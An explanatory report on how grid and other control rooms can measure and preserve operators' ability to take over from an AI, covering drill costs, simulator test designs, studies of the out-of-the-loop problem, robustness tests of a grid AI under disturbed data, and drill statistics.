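*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of the trade-off in keeping workers involved when the AI is better. Their involvement reduces output now, but they learn by doing, and the company may need that skill later. Workers may also take the skill to another employer, which changes how much the company gains from involving them and which workers it should involve. The paper does not measure the trade-off in a control room.

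A grid company could estimate the cost of practice per extra overload relieved, as in this example with invented figures. At €80 an hour, the practice plan costs about €30,000 a year. Suppose the AI fails during a storm once every ten years, for three hours. Two engineers can attempt eight overloads an hour. They relieve 85% of them with practice and 75% without it, so practice lets them relieve 2.4 more overloads during the failure. Ten years of practice cost about €300,000, or €125,000 for each extra overload relieved.

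Whether the practice is worth €125,000 for each overload it helps relieve depends on what happens when nobody finds a remedy. It is far too expensive if the only consequence is cutting 30 megawatts of wind output for an hour, which might cost €3,000, but cheap if the overload could start a blackout. A more reliable AI would raise the cost per relieved overload, to €625,000 if there were one such failure in 50 years. The calculation leaves out other benefits of practice, such as catching the AI's mistakes.

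Tasks meant to keep operators involved are make-work if nobody would miss the skill they preserve or the knowledge they provide, and the people doing them are likely to notice. Forecasting demand by hand is an example when the company has a second forecasting tool. One of the tutors said overseeing the AI was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Engineers have more reason to make an effort in the monthly drill if they know it rehearses a failure the company expects and they see the fallback plan change when the drill goes badly.

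## Testing performance and system stability

To judge whether its drills are worth the money, a company needs to know how well its engineers take over when the AI stops. It also needs to know how well the engineers and the AI work together on an ordinary evening, and whether the engineers notice the AI's mistakes. A single average would mostly reflect ordinary evenings, so the company has to test each situation separately.

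### AI working, AI wrong, AI gone

All three tests can take place in a simulator. In the first, engineers handle overloads for which the AI proposes good remedies. In the second, the AI proposes a remedy that would fail, and nobody warns the engineers. In the third, the AI manages the grid for an hour or two and then stops, and the engineers have to carry on by hand.

The company also needs a baseline in which the same engineers work without the AI from the start of the session. Suppose they relieve 80% of overloads in the baseline and 65% after the AI stops. The engineers have the same skills in both cases, so the 15-point difference reflects the out-of-the-loop problem. A fall in the baseline from one year to the next would suggest that the engineers are losing skill, which the audit measures.

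Some AI errors are harder for engineers to catch than others. If the AI chooses a poor remedy from correct data, an engineer who simulates the remedy will see it fail. If the AI reasons correctly from a false measurement and the engineer's simulator uses the same measurement, the remedy will pass the check and then fail on the real grid. The AI may also work as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee, such as a neighbouring company switching a line at the same moment. A company that tests its engineers only on the first kind of error will overestimate how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

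### What to measure

The table lists measures for all these conditions, with invented results from a single scenario for each.

| Measure | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Overloads relieved in time, and the cost of the remedies | 9 of 12, for €40,000 |
| Detection time | From the AI's failure until the engineer notices it | 50 seconds |
| Takeover time | From noticing the failure to the first correct action | 7 minutes |
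| Workload | A questionnaire on effort, time pressure and frustration | 70 out of 100 |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the grid's present and future state | 5 of 8 right |
| Overloads | How far and how long lines exceed their limits | Line 7 at 110% for 6 minutes |
| Cascades | Lines that trip as a result of an earlier trip | 2 |
| Delay spread | Delay to other trains per minute of the original delay | 24 minutes from 8, or 3 per minute |
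| Recovery time | From the first breach until the grid can again withstand the loss of one element | 35 minutes |

Tests should time detection and takeover separately because delays in each call for different improvements. An engineer who takes five minutes to notice that the AI has stopped needs a better alarm, while one who notices at once but takes 15 minutes to act needs a better display or more practice.

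Situation awareness is the hardest of these to measure. An examiner can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask the engineer which line has the highest load, but this interrupts the work. Asking while the scenario continues adds to the engineer's workload, and asking afterwards lets the engineer answer with hindsight.

Measuring the state of the network can reveal problems that the outcome doesn't show. Two teams may both relieve all 12 overloads, but one may leave several lines at 98% of their limits and the other at 80%. The simulation should therefore continue for about an hour after the last action, to show whether the next failure starts a cascade or whether a rescheduled train blocks a junction. The company can also count how often someone undoes an action within ten minutes. Frequent reversals suggest that the engineer and the AI are working against each other, even if no line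 trips.

### The evidence for a trade-off

Many researchers expect the arrangement that performs best while the AI is working to perform worst without it. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

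Christopher Wickens, a psychologist, named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the 30-person laboratory experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). For the meta-analysis, the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation raised the result being measured, and −1 that every increase lowered it.

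| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The benefit in routine work is clearer than the harm after a failure. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after a complete failure. Five found that more automation made performance worse, two found no difference, and two found a slight or moderate improvement. The correlations also give only the direction of an effect, not its size in minutes, which a grid company needs to know when it has a deadline to meet. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that takeover took ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer.

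The meta-analysis suggests that the harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and started to select actions. In a grid control room, that is the step from forecasting an overload on line 7 to recommending a remedy, and companies are now introducing AI at this step.

Few of the experiments used experienced operators. One that did, by Metzger and Parasuraman in 2005, gave 20 air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid than without it when it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14), and the unreliable condition always came last.

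### A test with licensed nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that such data were a weak basis for designing complex workplaces (*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*). In 2020, they tested the prediction in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*).

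Eight crews, each with three licensed operators, worked through four scenarios. Software helped them carry out written procedures, with a different degree of automation in each scenario, including one that was fully manual. The crew spent about half an hour testing 16 valves, and a pressure relief valve stuck open. A disturbance then hit the plant, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both times the crew had to stop the loss of coolant by closing another valve in the same pipe.

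The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation (p = 0.01), and the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in their scores. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault was in a valve, not in the software that assisted the crew. Software that still works might well help people handle a fault in the plant, and more automation might help more. But the stuck valve also kept the software from continuing its procedure, so the crew lost the software's support. Automation in real plants often stops for such reasons. Both kinds of failure can happen on a grid, and a company should test for both. The AI's server may crash, or a breaker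 may fail to open and leave the AI with a plan it can't complete.

They also objected that eight crews might be too few. Suppose more automation delays a crew's response, and the delay varies between crews with a standard deviation of one minute. A simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews would have an 80% chance of detecting the delay only if it averaged about 70 seconds. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or on the handling of the failure (p = 0.70), and reported statistical power of 94%. A large effect in those scenarios is therefore unlikely, but power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, and a smaller one could still matter to a company with a tight deadline.

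The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the experiment. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators could also have worked out what mattered by the time they answered. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the measure partly to avoid interrupting the crews. It probably shows whether operators understood the incident by the end, which is useful, but taking over depends on what they know when the automation stops.

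The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight because the questions addressed the prediction directly. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the operators might simply have disliked unfamiliar software. Both interpretations are possible, since people can feel less involved and still perform well.

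The experiment tested only the second half of the prediction. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether a gain in routine work makes takeover worse.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The nuclear software carried out prewritten steps, while the meta-analysis found the greatest risk where automation chooses what to do. For a grid company, the nuclear result is more reassuring about an AI that executes an approved switching sequence than about one that decides how to fix a problem. Skilled crews with colleagues, procedures and good displays may also cope better than people in a laboratory. But the crews had used the automation only for the experiment, so the experiment could not show what happens after operators have relied on such software for a year.

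Pak (2026) writes in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established effects such as the lumberjack effect with people trained for a limited task, and that nobody yet knows whether these effects apply when untrained people use generative AI for almost anything. A grid engineer who asks a language model about an overload is somewhere in between, because they are trained to run the grid but may have very little training in using the model.

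### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment, in which 47 graduate students of chemical engineering ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had the emergency procedures on screen. About half also had an AI that named the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm, and recommended the exact value to set, such as how far to open a nitrogen valve.

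Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control for a tank failed. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, a temperature control failed and alarms piled up. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone into the plant, and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

The group with the AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and kept closer to the values in the procedures. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lighter workload. However, the final outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same for both groups. A grid company that measured only response time would have overestimated the benefit of this AI.

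The situation awareness results are hard to interpret. Both awareness scores were lower in the group with the AI, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that these participants were less aware of the plant, although their abstract mentions increased awareness. The formula they give for one score subtracts the attention people had available from the attention the task demanded, so an easier task would lower the score, and part of the difference may just reflect the lighter workload. Eye tracking showed that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. This could leave them badly prepared for a wrong suggestion, but they never received one, because the researchers designed the scenarios so that the AI's advice was the best available.

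The experiment therefore compared people who had a working AI with people who had none. The group without the AI had never relied on it, so their results don't show how people perform when they lose it halfway through an emergency. An earlier experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students an aid for choosing the right procedure in a nuclear plant, and the aid cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

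Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the plant's data and the participant's actions, whether the participant would fail. It was right 95.8% of the time. A control room could use such a model to call in a colleague before an engineer gets into difficulty. But if only 5% of people fail, a model that always predicts success is right 95% of the time, so a company should ask how many failures the trained model caught and how many false warnings it gave.

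### Robustness and resilience of the AI alone

Grid researchers often test an AI by feeding it false data, with no operator involved. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to keep performing well despite disturbed data, and resilience as the ability to adapt and recover after performance has dropped.

Suppose an AI normally relieves 20 overloads a day. A fault in the data starts on Monday, and the AI relieves 18 overloads on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 16 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. Compared with normal, it misses 2 + 8 + 4 + 0 = 14 overloads. Its performance got worse for one day, from Monday to Tuesday, and then took two days to recover. A second AI might miss all 14 on Monday and be back to normal on Tuesday. Its total loss is the same and it recovers faster, but missing so many overloads in one day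 could cause a blackout on a grid.

Tjhay and colleagues compared an AI's performance on true and disturbed data. They measured robustness by how much reward the AI lost, how often the disturbance changed its action, how similar the new action was to the original, how long the grid survived and how much reward each action earned. For resilience, they measured the total loss, the time to the lowest point and the time from there to the best later result. They also tracked how closely the grid's state matched its state in the run with true data.

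They tested a standard published AI on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or 28 days. Three programs disturbed the AI's data in different ways:

- **Random faults.** A measurement dropped to zero or became inaccurate, for half an hour on average.
- **Small targeted changes.** At every step, the program altered measurements by up to 10% to make the AI's best action look less attractive. The researchers chose this limit because earlier work suggested that a grid company's usual checks would miss changes of that size.
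- **A learning attacker.** This program used reinforcement learning to discover when and how an attack would do the most damage.

The AI coped well with random faults and small targeted changes. When the chance of a new random fault was 20% at each step, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did with true data. Under the small targeted changes, survival and total reward stayed above 90% of normal. Under the learning attacker, survival, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30%. Testing only with random faults would not have revealed this weakness.

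Recovery time also varied. In one run under the learning attacker, the AI returned the grid to its undisturbed state about 100 minutes after a large deviation, but took nearly 17 hours after a smaller one. Under this attacker, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to get from its lowest point to its closest later match with the undisturbed state. This average may overstate the problem, because if the grid was practically back to normal on the first day but improved slightly on the fourth, the recovery is counted as ending on the fourth.

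### Why a stable AI can still make an unstable team

An engineer could make the combined system more stable than the AI alone. If the measurement for line 7 suddenly drops from 80 megawatts to zero while those for neighbouring lines stay the same, the engineer may suspect a broken sensor and ignore the AI's proposal. In the experiment by Tjhay and colleagues, the false values reached only the AI, but during a real sensor fault the engineer's screen might show them too. A company that repeats the test with engineers should therefore run it both with false values on the engineer's screen and with correct ones.

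Having engineers review the AI's actions can also make things worse. When random faults disturbed its data, the AI took more actions to earn the same reward. Under management by consent, each of those actions would be another proposal for an engineer to review. When the faults changed the AI's choice, the new action had almost nothing in common with the original (their average similarity was about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1). For example, an engineer might be three minutes into a six-minute review of a plan for substation 5 when the AI replaces it with one for substation 8. Either plan would relieve the overload, and the AI acting alone would have done so, but the engineer has to start again and may miss the deadline.

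A company can find such problems by using disturbed data to repeat its comparison of the AI alone, the engineers alone and the two together. If the two together do worse than the AI alone, the approval step is removing some of the AI's robustness.

### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET has written a protocol for testing AI on grids, railways and air traffic, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, it assesses how reliable, adaptable and efficient the AI is, and each sector has its own programs to simulate cyberattacks and failures. The protocol also covers workload, trust, usability and how well people and AI work together, which researchers can assess through the project's operator interface. Other measures cover co-learning, operators' autonomy and long-term effects.

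With so many indicators, a company can compare systems in detail, but some differences will appear by chance. If two systems perform equally well and the company tests 62 independent indicators at the usual 5% level, it should expect about three false differences. It should choose a few main measures before the test, such as overloads relieved after the AI stops and recovery time, and treat the others as clues. It also has to set the pass marks. Tjhay and colleagues, who belong to the project, left agreeing with decision-makers on thresholds for certifying an AI as safe to future work.

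The project has so far published more about AI on its own than about operators. Among the publications that CORDIS listed in March 2026, the evaluation of GridOptions was the only test with control room operators, and it did not cover cases where the AI was wrong or missing. The software milestones in a February 2026 presentation (Bessa, in *AINETUS*) were to bring the components together at the French grid company RTE in April 2026, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. The protocol will become much more informative when the project reports how operators perform under it, especially after the AI stops.

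### How many bad takeovers cancel the gain

All the figures in these calculations are invented. Suppose an AI saves €3,000 a shift by finding cheaper remedies, but engineers who have come to rely on it sometimes handle a takeover badly, at a cost of €600,000. If *p* is the chance of a bad takeover in any one shift, the gain disappears when

*p* × 600,000 = 3,000,

which gives *p* = 1/200. One bad takeover in 200 shifts therefore cancels the whole benefit. With three shifts a day, that is about one every 67 days.

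A bad takeover happens only when the AI stops and the engineers then fail, so the company can tolerate a higher failure rate per takeover if the AI rarely stops.

| The AI stops once in | Share of takeovers that can fail before the gain is gone |
|---|---|
| 20 shifts | 10% |
| 50 shifts | 25% |
| 100 shifts | 50% |
| 200 shifts | 100% |

If the AI stops less often than once in 200 shifts, it pays for itself even if every takeover fails. A company could therefore reasonably use an AI that makes takeovers worse, if the AI is reliable enough and a bad takeover can't cost more than €600,000.

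Drills can show how often takeovers fail, but a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose engineers complete 60 takeover drills without a failure. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *q*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.049.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5%, or one takeover in 20. When no drill fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of drills. If one of the 60 drills had failed, the limit would be about 8%.

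Whether 60 drills are enough depends on what a failure costs. If the AI stops once in 50 shifts and 5% of takeovers fail, there is one failed takeover per 1,000 shifts. At €600,000 per failure, that averages €600 a shift, so most of the €3,000 gain remains. But if a failed takeover could start a blackout costing €100 million, the same rate would cost €100,000 a shift. To show that this cost is below €3,000 a shift, the company would need about 2,000 drills without a single failure, which would take twelve engineers almost 14 years at one drill each a month. The company would do better to limit the damage, for example by automatically cutting wind output if nobody takes over in time.

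The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real failures. If 12 engineers do five drills each, the result is weak evidence of how a thirteenth engineer would perform. If all 60 drills take place on quiet afternoons, we also learn little about how engineers would perform during a storm.

### Signs that a test is misleading

**The participants expect a failure.** People often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch later ones because they have started to look for them. In the nuclear experiment, a valve stuck open in all four scenarios, so the crews may have been ready for it after the first, although their performance still varied considerably. Only the first failure in a session is truly unexpected for each engineer, so a company should report the results for that failure separately and hide other unexpected failures among ordinary drills over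 the year.

**Students stand in for operators**, which is more acceptable for some measures than for others. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reports experiments at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, found that a suitably adapted task placed comparable mental demands on students and experts. Students can therefore help identify screens that cause too much work. But they may not take over control as well as operators do. On a simplified reactor simulator, four licensed operators did better than students had in earlier experiments. A grid company could use students to compare early versions of a display, but it needs to test takeover with its own engineers.

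**All the testing happens in one short session.** The formaldehyde scenarios each lasted less than 20 minutes, long enough to measure how quickly people follow advice. But it may take months for operators to learn where an AI tends to fail, stop checking it, or lose the skill of working without it. These changes affect the result in opposite directions, so a short test may make the AI look better or worse than it will be after a year. Repeating the takeover test at each skill audit would show which effect is larger.

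The company has no baseline for how operators perform without the AI, so it can't tell whether a poor result after the AI stops comes from the handover, a loss of skill or unusually hard cases.
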